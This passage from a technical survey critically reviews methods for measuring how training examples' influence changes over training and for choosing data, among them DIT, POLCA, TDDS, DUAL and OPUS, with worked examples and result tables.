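An example's influence during a window of training is measured against a run that never uses the example, so it isn't the effect of removing the example during that window alone. Suppose training uses an example only in the first epoch. Without it, the test loss is 0.08 higher after that epoch but only 0.04 higher after the next, because other examples partly make up for its absence. The example's influence in the second epoch is then −0.04, as if it were harmful, although that epoch didn't use it.

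Xu and Wu divided training into early, middle and late stages, ranked examples by influence in each, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The strength of the link between early and late influence depends on the dataset, although Xu and Wu describe it as weak. For logistic regression on digits, tau was 0.15, so about 58% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings, compared with 50% by chance. For logistic regression on newsgroup posts, tau was 0.78, so 89% of pairs were in the same order.

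Influence in the middle stage agreed much better with influence over the whole run (tau between 0.72 and 0.89). Xu and Wu therefore suggest that one could find the influential examples before training ends. Some of this agreement is automatic, because an example's influence over the whole run is the sum of its influence in the three stages.

DIT's estimates were accurate when checked against full retraining, with a correlation of 0.99 for logistic regression and between 0.90 and 0.98 for the small neural network on digits. Influence functions reached only 0.25 to 0.33 on that network. DIT was less accurate for highly fluctuating examples, with a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.95 for stable ones. The main accuracy comparison used the whole run as the window, so it doesn't show that estimates for short windows are as good.

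Xu and Wu also used DIT to find wrong labels. In one test, they flipped the labels of 51 digits, a fifth of the training set, and counted how many of them were among the 51 examples that DIT ranked as most harmful.

| Model | Influence functions | DIT, whole run | DIT, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 48.6 | 48.7 | 42.9 |
| Small neural network | 22.3 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Convolutional network | 31.0 | 46.2 | 48.7 |

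They conclude that the period when training converges is the best time to detect corrupted examples. At this noise level, that was true for the convolutional network but not for logistic regression, and the timing made almost no difference for the small network.

A larger test used a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. Xu and Wu labelled between 100 and 300 pictures of bramblings, a kind of finch, as daisies and fine-tuned the model for one epoch. DIT found at least 98% of the wrong labels. The test didn't compare DIT with ranking the pictures by loss, which might have worked just as well because a pretrained model can probably already tell a bird from a flower.

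### Which stages of training matter most?

Large language models often train on each example only once, so an example's influence depends partly on when it is used. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) estimates how the final model would change if one example were missing from the single step that used it. It represents the example by a data value embedding, a vector that describes how much of the example's original effect on the parameters remains at the end of training. The inner product of this vector with a test example's gradient estimates how removing the training example would change the test loss.

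The calculation works backwards from the last step and approximates the Hessian using the gradients themselves. For an example $n$ in a step with learning rate $\eta_t$, the embedding is

$$v_n = \eta_t\, g_n - \eta_t \sum_{m \text{ used later}} (g_m \cdot g_n)\, v_m .$$

Each later example with a similar gradient reduces what remains of an earlier example's push. Suppose the model trains on eleven identical examples in a row, each with a gradient of length 1, at a learning rate of 0.1. The last one keeps its full push of 0.1. Each earlier copy keeps 10% less than the one after it, so the first keeps only about 0.035. The model still benefits from what it learned from the first copy, but it would have learned most of that from the others.

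Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection, and then applied the method to it. Examples used in a brief period at the start of training had high influence on the final model. Examples used in the long stretch that followed had low influence, and influence rose gradually towards the end.

They attribute the early peak to large gradients that moved the parameters a long way before later gradients became much smaller. Influence rises at the end because the last examples have few similar ones after them to replace their influence. This late influence comes from an example's position in the run and doesn't mean that the example was difficult for the model. Training again with the data in a different order would show whether high influence depends on the example or its position.

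To check the estimates, Wang and colleagues retrained a small network on handwritten digits, leaving out individual images. The embeddings predicted the effects well, both for images removed from only the last epoch and for images removed from every epoch. Influence functions can't distinguish these cases, and they correlated only weakly with the effects in either.

Wang and colleagues trained the language model on data whose gradients pointed in a similar direction to those of a validation set. Selecting data this way only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting it throughout. Selecting data only during the early peak, less than 4% of the run, gave about half of the improvement. This suggests that the middle of the run is a poor time to spend computation on choosing data. A stronger test would include a run that selected data only in the middle,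 for the same number of steps. These experiments compare whole stages of training, so they don't test the estimates for individual examples.

Another limitation is that the formula describes plain gradient descent. Wang and colleagues use it to approximate Adam, but it omits Adam's rescaling of gradients.

### When help turns into harm

The same example can help the model learn another one early in training and get in the way later. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, track this by measuring how two examples' losses vary together when the parameters vary around a checkpoint. If the variation is small and equally large in every direction, with variance $\sigma^2$, then

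$$\text{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j) \approx \sigma^2\, g_i \cdot g_j .$$

In that simple case, the measure is proportional to an entry in the earlier table of gradient pairs. A positive covariance means that giving one example more weight should lower the other's loss. Lee and colleagues report the covariance with its sign reversed, so a negative value in their results means that one example helps the other.

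They predict that influence will often peak when a model moves from one way of solving a task to another. If the parameters are in the new solution with probability $p$ and in the old one otherwise, the difference between the solutions adds

$$p\,(1-p)\,(\text{difference in } \ell_i)\,(\text{difference in } \ell_j)$$

to the covariance. If the new solution lowers one loss by 0.4 and the other by 0.2, this term is 0.02 halfway through the transition and only about 0.004 when $p$ is 0.95. If the new solution lowers one loss and raises the other, the term is negative.

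To test the prediction, Lee and colleagues used a small linear network that learned the properties of plants and animals. The network separated animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. The dog example at first helped the network learn about sparrows, because both are animals, but hindered it while the network was learning to separate mammals from birds. Influence peaked as the network began to learn each new distinction.

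Retraining without the dog example produced a similar pattern over time. Lee and colleagues then removed examples only during short windows, and found that removal had the largest effect when the window covered the estimated peak. This is stronger evidence than the similar pattern, because it shows that the example mattered most at that time. But the network was small, and its task had a known hierarchy.

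Lee and colleagues found similar changes between groups of tokens in the Pythia language models. One group consisted of tokens that continued a pattern from earlier in the text, which models learn to predict using a mechanism called an induction circuit. If "Mr Dursley" appears once, the circuit helps the model predict "Dursley" after the next "Mr". The influence of such tokens on one another began to grow around step 128 and peaked at about step 30,000, which matches earlier findings about when the circuit develops. Training on one delimiter, such as an opening or closing bracket or quotation mark, at first helped the model learn others, but later interfered as the model learned to tell them apart.

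The Pythia results show only that influence and abilities changed at similar times. To test for a causal link, Lee and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch and gave repeated patterns extra weight at different stages. The circuit formed much faster when they added the weight as formation was beginning than when they added it earlier. Timing therefore mattered for these patterns as a group, but the experiment doesn't verify the influence of any one token.

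Sign changes are also a reason to keep scores separate by stage. If an example lowers another's loss by 0.4 early in training and raises it by 0.3 later, the net reduction is 0.1. TracIn would give this total, which is correct for the run but hides both effects. Splitting each window's projection score into contributions from pairs of examples would reveal them.

Lee and colleagues base their predictions on a theory of Bayesian learning, which describes a probability distribution over parameters. They acknowledge that the link between that theory and ordinary gradient descent is still missing.

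### Groups with opposing gradients

Sometimes two groups of examples interfere with each other repeatedly, so that each group's loss rises whenever the other's falls. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) describes earlier work on such opposing signals, in which Rosenfeld and Risteski found that the loss oscillates along different directions for different examples, mainly because of features that people can recognise.

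A model with one parameter and two equal-sized groups is enough to produce the effect. If the groups' losses are $\tfrac12(\theta - 1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta + 1)^2$, and training starts at $\theta = 0.3$ with a learning rate of 2 on the average loss, each step reverses the sign of $\theta$.

| Step | θ | Loss of group A | Loss of group B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.845 | 0.545 |
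| 1 | −0.3 | 0.845 | 0.245 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.845 | 0.545 |

The average loss stays flat while each group's loss changes by 0.6 at every step. With a learning rate of 0.5, $\theta$ halves at each step and the oscillation dies out, but the groups' losses are still minimized at different values of $\theta$. At $\theta = 0$, their gradients are −1 and 1. Lowering the learning rate can therefore stop the reversals without removing the underlying conflict between the groups' gradients.

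In real data, one can look for opposing groups by correlating examples' signed scores across steps. Two clusters whose scores are negatively correlated are good candidates, and their examples may suggest a feature the clusters share. To check that the clusters conflict, one can take a small training step on one and measure the loss on the other. Removing one cluster for a short stretch of training would show whether the other's scores stop reversing.

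### Splitting an example's score by direction

A smooth loss curve for a single example may also hide sudden learning, if its loss drops sharply along one direction in parameter space and changes at other times along others. Kangaslahti and colleagues developed Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA) to find such drops. It adapts LCA, replacing individual parameters with chosen directions. For a direction $b$ of length 1, the first-order change in example $n$'s loss is

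$$\langle b, g_n \rangle \, \langle b, \Delta\theta \rangle .$$

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these changes add up to $g_n \cdot \Delta\theta$, the projection score with its sign reversed. The table uses the two parameters as directions to split the scores from the earlier three-example set, where the update was (−0.2, −0.3).

| Example | Change along the first direction | Change along the second direction | Total change in loss |
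|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

Example 3's loss barely changes overall because the fall along the second direction offsets most of the rise along the first.

POLCA adds a curvature term, $\tfrac12 \lambda_n \langle b, \Delta\theta \rangle^2$, where $\lambda_n$ is the curvature of the example's loss along $b$. Computing $\lambda_n$ for every example would take too long, so Kangaslahti and colleagues approximate it with the curvature of the whole dataset's loss, scaled by how much the example's gradient along $b$ changed compared with the dataset's. If the approximation holds, adding the term is nearly the same as averaging the example's gradients from the start and end of the step.

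They report that the curvature term makes little difference. The published comparison gives a cosine similarity of 0.0005 and a distance of 0.99987 between the curves with and without it. Those values would mean the curves are almost unrelated, so the two numbers are probably in the wrong columns.

At each of a series of checkpoints, Kangaslahti and colleagues take the direction in which the loss curves most sharply and keep only the part that earlier directions don't cover. Because movement along these directions may be mere oscillation, they discard any direction along which the average loss rose over the run. For each direction they keep, they discard the tokens whose loss rose along it, group the remaining tokens that have similar loss curves, and drop the outliers.

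The main test used a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for clusters of these digits, and for clusters with a "hidden breakthrough", a sudden change after the average loss had flattened at about step 1,000.

| Curves used for clustering | Carrying digits in the purest cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
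|---|---|---|
| Whole loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| LCA, with individual parameters | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA without the curvature term | 94.8% | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

A purity of 51.4% is close to chance, since two random digits add up to ten or more 45% of the time. POLCA had an advantage over whole losses because it could pick the best cluster from up to 50 directions. But random directions had a similar advantage and did almost as well, so the high purity is better evidence for splitting the loss than for choosing these particular directions.

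The choice of directions greatly affected the number of hidden breakthroughs, but the definition of a breakthrough is broad. It uses the moment when a curve's slope increases most over 100 steps on either side, and even a curve that only fluctuates has such a moment. For a falling loss, the printed formula also picks the end of a sharp drop instead of its start. Late oscillation is most likely in sharply curved directions, so some of the 35.5% may be oscillation that the filter missed. Repeating the run with a lower learning rate would help show how much.

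For each direction, the filter removed an average of 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens. Kangaslahti and colleagues take this as a sign that any one direction is irrelevant to many examples, but random fluctuations in loss would also remove about half. Because the filter discards tokens whose loss rose along the direction, the clusters leave out many of the conflicts that someone studying opposing groups would want to see.

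Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a transformer with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They discarded four of their 30 directions. For 22 of the remaining 26, they could describe at least one cluster with one or two parts of speech, and they refined these descriptions by hand. One cluster involved predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the losses of two kinds of noun phrase moved in opposite ways. Many clusters' curves changed suddenly at times when the tokens' total losses changed smoothly.

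These results show that related tokens' losses changed together along the same direction, but not that movement along that direction taught the model the skill. A direct test would be to restart training from a checkpoint before the breakthrough and block movement along that direction. The evidence that this movement taught the skill would be much stronger if the model then failed to learn carrying but still improved at sums that don't require carrying, and if blocking a random direction had no such effect.

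Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that one direction may mix several concepts and that the best choice of directions is an open question. They have tested POLCA only on small language models. It needs frequent checkpoints, and finding the directions takes a lot of computation, so using it on larger models would probably require fewer checkpoints and directions that are easier to compute. Labelling clusters by parts of speech also misses skills unrelated to grammar.

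### Mapping influence between examples

Another way to study changing scores is to draw a graph with an arrow from each example to every other, labelled with how much a step on the first changes the second's loss. The arrows need a direction because influence is symmetric only to first order. *D³* (2026), a paper on scheduling data for language models, shows this for batches of examples. The curvature term depends on which example the step uses. Suppose two examples have losses of $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and $2\theta^2$, the parameter is at 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. To first order, a step on either example lowers the other's loss by 0.4. With curvature included, a step on the first lowers the second's loss by 0.38, but a step on the second lowers the first's loss by only 0.32, because that step is four times as long.

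In *Uncovering Hidden Training Dynamics in Neural Networks via Inter-Sample Influence Graphs*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues build inter-sample influence graphs during training. They simulate steps on different batches and estimate each arrow in the graph from the resulting changes in loss. Simulating a step is a form of intervention, but it tests only the step's immediate effect.

Tai and colleagues report that the graphs go through distinct phases during training. They also average the influence examples have on one another into a single number, which correlates strongly with test accuracy when some labels are wrong. They suggest using this number to judge a model before test results are available. Wrong labels could produce this correlation on their own, since they lower test accuracy and also make examples' gradients conflict. Comparing models trained with the same share of wrong labels would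 show whether the number still predicts accuracy.

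## Using the scores to choose training data

Per-sample scores can reduce the data a model trains on in two ways. Pruning means scoring every example during one training run, discarding the low-scoring ones and using the rest in later runs. The scores therefore have to stay useful in a different run, perhaps with a different model. Online selection scores a new set of candidates at every step and trains on only some of them. These scores have to be accurate only for the next step, but the program computes them thousands of times.

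### When does pruning save computation?

Pruning starts with a training run on the full dataset, which adds to the computation it requires. A convenient unit of computation is the full epoch, which processes as many examples as the original dataset contains. Zhang and colleagues train ResNet-18 for 200 epochs each on CIFAR-100 and on every pruned version of it. If they keep 10% of the images, those 200 epochs take as much computation as 20 full epochs. The totals below use their published scoring periods.

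| Pruning rate | Scoring | Training on the subset | Total full epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 | 140 | 230 |
| 50% | 70 | 100 | 170 |
| 70% | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 80% | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 | 30 |

At a pruning rate of 30%, the whole procedure takes longer than training on the full dataset. The total times also leave out the search for the best scoring period. In a second set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues train on the pruned data for proportionally more epochs, such as 400 when half the images remain. This improves accuracy, but training on the subset then takes as much computation as training on the full dataset, even before counting the scoring.

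On ImageNet, they trained ResNet-34 for 90 epochs to collect scores and for 60 epochs on the pruned data. When they kept 10% of the images, those 60 epochs took as much computation as six epochs on the full dataset, so collecting the scores took 15 times as much computation as training on the pruned data.

Someone who needs only one model could more simply use the compute for the 30 full epochs in the last row of the table to train briefly on all 50,000 images. This would probably give a better model than any run limited to 5,000 of them. Pruning makes more sense if many later runs share the subset, as in a search over model designs, or if storage is limited.

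Cho and colleagues designed DUAL, their score based on the mean and spread of an example's predictions, to make scoring faster. They report that, compared with earlier methods that need a complete training run, it takes 15% of the time on the CIFAR datasets and 66% on ImageNet. At a pruning rate of 90%, TDDS needs only 10 of 200 epochs, or 5%, if the user already knows when to stop.

### How much better than random is TDDS?

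The main TDDS results, from 2023, include test accuracies on CIFAR-100, where ResNet-18 reaches 78.21% with all the data. The comparison methods include EL2N, the error score of Paul and colleagues, and Moderate, which keeps the examples whose distances in the model's feature space are near the median.

| Pruning rate | Random | EL2N | Moderate | TDDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75.53% | 76.89% | 74.60% | 77.56% |
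| 50% | 71.95% | 67.57% | 70.29% | 74.04% |
| 70% | 64.59% | 36.45% | 62.81% | 67.78% |
| 80% | 57.79% | 17.31% | 56.52% | 63.01% |
| 90% | 46.68% | 9.10% | 41.82% | 54.51% |

At the 90% rate, TDDS beat random selection by 7.83 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and by only 1.69 on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues emphasise its lead of at least 12.69 points over the other methods, but the best of those, Moderate, did worse than random selection.

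A ResNet-34 trained on 10% of ImageNet reached 53.91% accuracy with images chosen by TDDS and 52.63% with images chosen at random, compared with 73.54% on the full dataset. Zhang and colleagues don't report the spread between runs for this experiment, so it is hard to tell how much of the 1.28-point difference is due to chance.

The results were better for Swin-T, a vision transformer, at lower pruning rates. With half of ImageNet removed, Swin-T reached 78.33% accuracy with TDDS and 74.54% with random selection, compared with 79.58% on all the data. Scoring took 100 epochs and training on the subset took the equivalent of 150 full epochs, so the total was below the usual 300. With a quarter of the images removed, TDDS reached 79.76%, slightly better than training on all the data, but the total rose to the equivalent of 425 full epochs.

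Training settings can matter more than the choice of images. Zhang and colleagues found that smaller batches helped at high pruning rates, so they reduced the batch size from 128 to 32 when they kept 10% of the data. On CIFAR-100, this raised the accuracy of random selection from 34.88% to 46.68%, a larger gain than TDDS's lead over random selection. They suggest that small batches prevent overfitting. Smaller batches also mean more updates, about 31,300 instead of 7,800 over 200 epochs, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

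### Do the results support projection?

TDDS combines several ideas, some of which Zhang and colleagues tested separately. In one test on CIFAR-100, they first replaced EL2N, an error score, with its variance over time, then used the variance of their measure of prediction change instead.

| Pruning rate | EL2N | Variance of EL2N | TDDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76.89% | 77.47% | 77.56% |
| 50% | 67.57% | 73.93% | 74.04% |
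| 70% | 36.45% | 67.04% | 67.78% |
| 80% | 17.31% | 58.21% | 63.01% |
| 90% | 9.10% | 40.36% | 54.51% |

At rates up to 70%, nearly all of the improvement comes from using variance over time. The second replacement, which is supposed to bring in the projection, adds at most 0.74 points at these rates. At 90%, it adds 14.15 points and raises the result from below random to above it.

But TDDS measures the change in predictions with a KL divergence, not a projection. Replacing the divergence with the change in log loss, which to first order is the projection score, lowered accuracy by 15.97 points at the 90% rate. Zhang and colleagues don't name the dataset for this test. If the setup matches the main CIFAR-100 experiment, the log-loss version reached about 38.5%, well below random selection. With the same drop on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, it would also be below random selection.

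This is evidence against using the variance of log-loss changes for heavy pruning. It is weaker evidence against projection itself, because the logged losses come from different points in each epoch and so include timing noise. The log-loss version was also slightly better than the divergence at a pruning rate of 30%. None of the experiments pruned using projections computed for each example, with or without their sign.

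The other large effect comes from weighting the kept images by their scores during training. Removing these weights lowered accuracy by 6.55 points at the 90% rate. Under the same assumption about the dataset, the unweighted version reached about 48%, which is 1.3 points above random selection. Most of TDDS's lead may therefore come from the weighting rather than the choice of images. Applying the same weighting to a random subset would test this. The weights should average 1 in that test, because otherwise they would also change the size of the training steps.

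Tuning may also account for part of the lead. Zhang and colleagues searched for the best scoring period and window length at each pruning rate, and they mention no validation set. If they compared settings by test accuracy, the accuracies reported for the best settings are probably a little too high, because the best of many noisy results tends to be partly luck. Random selection has no such settings to tune, so it doesn't get this benefit. Luck is unlikely to explain the 7.83-point lead, but it could explain some of the smaller ones.

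Cho and colleagues reran TDDS and found almost no advantage over random selection. On CIFAR-100, the two were within 0.3 points of each other at pruning rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. At 90%, TDDS reached 47.93% and random selection 45.09%. On CIFAR-10 at 90% pruning, TDDS was 1.25 points worse than random selection.

The published settings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the same at the 90% rate, so using the CIFAR-10 settings for both datasets can't explain the CIFAR-100 result at that rate. Their 47.93% is very close to the estimate of 48% for TDDS without weights, so they may have trained on the subset without the weights. Omitting the weights would not explain the results at lower rates, where the weights mattered less in the original experiments.

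### Covering the whole dataset

Ranking methods score each example separately, but an example's value also depends on which others are kept. If a method keeps only the most difficult images, the model may never train on a typical member of a class. Coverage-centric coreset selection (CCS), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2022, addresses this by dividing the range of difficulty scores into bins and taking the same number of examples from each.

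Zhang and colleagues left CCS out of their main comparison, the source of the 7.83-point lead. On clean data, they compared CCS with TDDS only at pruning rates up to 70%. With the longer training schedule, TDDS was ahead by 0.10 to 0.92 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.53 to 0.81 points on CIFAR-100.

The margins were often just as narrow when Zhang and colleagues chose images with ResNet-18 and trained other networks on them. At a pruning rate of 70% on CIFAR-100, CCS beat TDDS with both VGG-16 (64.40% to 64.08%) and ShuffleNet (61.31% to 61.07%). With ResNet-50, TDDS led by 1.82 to 3.81 points. On CIFAR-10, however, the published ResNet-50 accuracies are identical to those for ResNet-18 for all eight methods in both tables. This is probably a copying error, so those figures are not evidence that the chosen images suit a second network.

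Cho and colleagues compared the methods at the higher rates as well. The results with 10% of the images were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.74% | 45.09% |
| TDDS | 82.49% | 47.93% |
| CCS | 85.92% | 54.23% |
| DUAL, highest scores | 54.95% | 34.38% |
| DUAL with Beta sampling | 87.09% | 54.54% |

Keeping the images with the highest DUAL scores was much worse than choosing at random. The successful version draws images at random with unequal probabilities. Each image's probability is proportional to its DUAL score multiplied by a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, evaluated at the image's mean predicted probability. The centre of the curve is

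$$1 - (1-\mu_D)\,(1 - r^{c}) ,$$

where $r$ is the pruning rate, $\mu_D$ is the mean prediction of the highest-scoring image, and $c$ is a setting chosen for the dataset. If $\mu_D = 0.3$ and $c = 4$, the centre is 0.31 at a pruning rate of 30% and 0.76 at 90%. The method therefore includes more easy images as the subset gets smaller.

In this comparison, DUAL with Beta sampling beat TDDS by 6.61 points on CIFAR-100. It beat CCS by only 0.31 points, less than the reported spread of CCS's results. Cho and colleagues also report 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 10% of the images, which they describe as the best result at the time. The sampling rule matters as much as the score here, since it added 20 points to DUAL's result on CIFAR-100.

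### Wrong labels and damaged images

TDDS had a larger advantage on imperfect data. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-100 images a wrong label. In another, they damaged 20% of the images with noise, blur, fog, low resolution or blocked-out areas. The table shows the accuracies with 10% of the data.

| Training data | Random | CCS | TDDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong labels | 22.74% | 15.49% | 39.32% |
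| 20% damaged images | 37.30% | 30.16% | 49.35% |

The KL divergence may help with wrong labels because it doesn't use the label. A wrong label can raise an image's score only after training on it has changed the model's predictions. At the 90% rate, scoring stops after ten epochs, when the network has probably memorised few of the wrong labels. Counting the wrong labels in each subset would show whether TDDS avoids them or its advantage comes from something else, such as the weights.

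Cho and colleagues also report that DUAL does especially well on noisy data. Their scores from early in training excluded nearly all of the mislabelled examples, whereas a score from the end of training tends to favour them.

Vo, Nguyen and Gupta (2026), in *TAKE*, call this tendency hard-sample bias. They work on text dataset distillation, which replaces a large collection of text with a tiny synthetic one. By the end of training, the gradients of well-learned examples have almost vanished, while mislabelled or unusual examples still have long ones. Suppose clean examples have gradients no longer than $\epsilon$ and noisy ones have gradients at least as long as $\delta$. If the score is the influence function of an example on its own loss, the average for noisy examples exceeds the average for clean ones by at least

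$$\frac{\delta^2 - \kappa\,\epsilon^2}{\lambda_{\max}} ,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and $\kappa$ is its ratio to the smallest. With $\delta = 2$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\lambda_{\max} = 10$ and $\kappa = 10$, the gap is at least 0.39.

The bound guarantees a bias only if $\delta/\epsilon$ is greater than $\sqrt{\kappa}$. Many eigenvalues of a deep network's Hessian are close to zero, so $\kappa$ can be very large, though Vo and colleagues consider the condition mild. If $\kappa$ is a million, the noisy gradients would have to be more than 1,000 times as long as the clean ones. For squared gradient length, the gap is at least $\delta^2 - \epsilon^2$, so the argument is much stronger for scores that don't correct for curvature.

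Vo and colleagues' method, TAKE, measures gradient lengths at many checkpoints instead of one. They train a linear classifier on top of a frozen text encoder, so they need gradients only for the classifier. They normalise the lengths at each checkpoint, use reciprocals to reduce the weight of examples with persistently large gradients, and combine the results into one weight per example.

TAKE then uses the weights to choose among texts written by a language model. Taking the highest-weighted texts could select several near-copies, so TAKE uses optimal transport, which finds the closest overall match between two collections of points. A second copy does little to improve the match, which leaves room for a text from a part of the data not yet covered.

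Vo and colleagues report that TAKE matches or beats earlier text distillation methods on six language benchmarks, using 0.1% of the original data or 20 examples per class. Part of this result comes from the synthetic texts and the matching step. The scores use only gradient length, so the result supports tracking examples over time but doesn't show whether using gradient direction helps.

### Choosing text at every training step

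Online selection avoids a separate scoring run. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to pretraining, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of general text. In the paper's GPT-2 experiments, the program takes 32 candidate sequences at a time and selects 16 for training.

OPUS first estimates how each candidate would move the parameters. If $g_z$ is the candidate's gradient and $P_t$ is the optimiser's current preconditioner, the candidate's effective update is $u_z = P_t\, g_z$, apart from the learning rate and a minus sign. The program then compares this update with the gradient $g_{\text{target}}$ of text that represents what the model should learn:

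$$U_z = \eta\, u_z \cdot g_{\text{target}} \;-\; \eta^2\, u_z \cdot \sum_{j \text{ chosen}} u_j .$$

The first term estimates how much a training step on the candidate would lower the loss on the target text. An ordinary projection score instead measures how much an update that has already happened benefited one example.

The preconditioner can reverse the ranking of two candidates. Suppose their gradients are (4, 0) and (0, 1), and the target gradient is (1, 1). Their inner products with the target are 4 and 1, so the first candidate ranks higher. If Adam's estimates of typical gradient size are 4 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, the effective updates are (1, 0) and (0, 2). The inner products are then 1 and 2, so the second candidate ranks higher.

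OPUS approximates the optimiser's response to a batch as a sum of separate responses to its examples. For AdamW, it fixes the estimates of gradient size at their values before the step. Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts the update to each weight matrix to be about equally large in all of the matrix's main directions. OPUS replaces this adjustment with a fixed linear map based on the current momentum.

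The second term in the formula discourages redundant choices. Suppose the learning rate is 0.3, the target gradient is (1, 0.5), and three candidates have these effective updates:

| Candidate | Effective update | Initial score | Score after choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 0.60 | chosen |
| B | (2, 0) | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| C | (1, 1) | 0.45 | 0.27 |

A and B initially have the same score, but C scores higher than B once the batch includes A. With a learning rate of 0.01, the penalty would be too small to change the ranking. The derivation of the penalty contains the Hessian of the target loss, which OPUS replaces with the identity matrix. This treats curvature as the same in all directions, although it varies greatly in real networks.

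To choose the target text, Wang and colleagues use a separate model that turns text into vectors to compare benchmark questions with documents from the pretraining collection. They keep the most similar documents until they have 30 million tokens. These documents resemble the training data more closely than the questions do, which makes their gradients less noisy. The target gradient is still noisy, however, because it comes from only eight sequences at each step. OPUS therefore draws candidates at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{U_z/\tau}$, so candidates with higher scores are more likely to be chosen but not certain to be. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the sampling favours high scores.

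Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 30 billion tokens of web text using Muon. The average accuracy on ten benchmarks was 41.75% with OPUS and 40.29% with random selection. About 1.15 points of the 1.46-point gain came from WSC, a test of pronoun reference, where accuracy was 48.08% with OPUS and 36.54% with random selection. Those percentages fit 50 and 38 correct answers out of 104, so 12 answers could account for most of the average gain.

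They report a larger saving when they continued training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on scientific text. OPUS gave better results with 0.5 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 3 billion. However, the target text gives OPUS information about the benchmarks that random selection lacks, so part of its advantage may come from that information rather than from the gradient scores. A useful control would be to train the model on the target documents more often, without scoring anything.

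Wang and colleagues report 4.7% extra computation. The figure is low partly because they score only 512 tokens of each sequence. GPT-2 Large trains on sequences of 24,576 tokens, so scoring two candidate sequences for each one kept processes about 4% as many tokens as training does. For GPT-2 XL, which trains on sequences of 6,144 tokens, the share is about 17%, so the overhead is probably higher. They also describe compressing each layer's gradients to 8,192 numbers, but they state both that scoring used this compression and that the runs disabled it by default.

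### Should the scores match the optimiser?

OPUS assumes that scores should follow the optimiser's update. Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026), in *OptiSelect*, tested this with five optimisers on models of 124 million and 720 million parameters. They used the OPUS scoring rule with twice as many candidates as training examples. The target was a fixed mixture of text from five benchmark tasks. After the same number of training steps, selection changed the loss on those tasks as follows.

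| Optimiser | Fall in loss, 124M model | Fall in loss, 720M model |
|---|---|---|
| AdEMAMix | 0.135 | 0.096 |
| AdamW | 0.119 | 0.104 |
| Sophia | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Lion | 0.018 | −0.004 |
| D-Muon | −0.015 | 0.049 |

Fan and colleagues attribute the differences to how much the scores vary between candidates. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, keeping the better-scoring half increases the drop in loss from one step by about $0.8\sigma$. If the scores are nearly the same, selection adds little.

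This can happen with Lion, which uses only the sign of each entry in the update. Suppose a parameter's momentum is 1 and Lion combines 90% of it with 10% of a candidate's gradient. Candidates with gradients of 2 and −3 give totals of 1.1 and 0.6. Both totals are positive, so Lion would change the parameter in the same way for either candidate, while AdamW's updates would differ.

Fan and colleagues checked the theory by measuring the scores in 15 training runs. The chosen candidates' average was usually about $0.8\sigma$ above the overall average. This supports the assumption that the scores follow a bell curve, but it doesn't show that they predict real changes in loss. The results in the table are better evidence, although each comes from a single random seed and the smallest could easily be noise.

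They then trained with one optimiser and scored examples with another's preconditioner. AdamW's scores worked best under AdamW, as expected, but they also worked best under D-Muon, where even plain gradients gave better results than D-Muon's own scores. The score that most closely matches the optimiser may therefore not be the most useful. However, the D-Muon scores used an approximation to save compute, so their weakness could come from the approximation rather than from Muon's real update.

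The gains in the table disappear if the comparison counts all the tokens the model processes. Each step with selection runs a full forward and backward pass on twice as many tokens as it trains on. When both methods processed the same number of tokens, selection gave worse loss and accuracy than ordinary training for all five optimisers.

The same theory explains why. Let $\mu$ be the average fall in loss from an ordinary step. One selected step lowers the loss by about $\mu + 0.8\sigma$, while two ordinary steps, which process the same number of tokens, lower it by about $2\mu$. Selection is better only if $0.8\sigma$ is greater than $\mu$. For example, if $\mu$ is 0.010 and $\sigma$ is 0.005, one selected step lowers the loss by 0.014 and two ordinary steps lower it by 0.020.

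Fan and colleagues prove that, under the bell-curve assumption, the gain from selection per token read is highest with twice as many candidates as training examples. The gain is $0.40\sigma$ at that ratio and $0.32\sigma$ with four times as many candidates. This result helps in choosing the number of candidates, but it doesn't show that selection beats ordinary training. Reducing the compute used for scoring, as OPUS does by using short extracts, is the more promising way to close the gap with ordinary training.

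### Testing a selection method

A test needs more than one baseline, because a method's advantage can come from several places. For a pruning method, these runs help separate them:

| Comparison run | What it tests |
|---|---|
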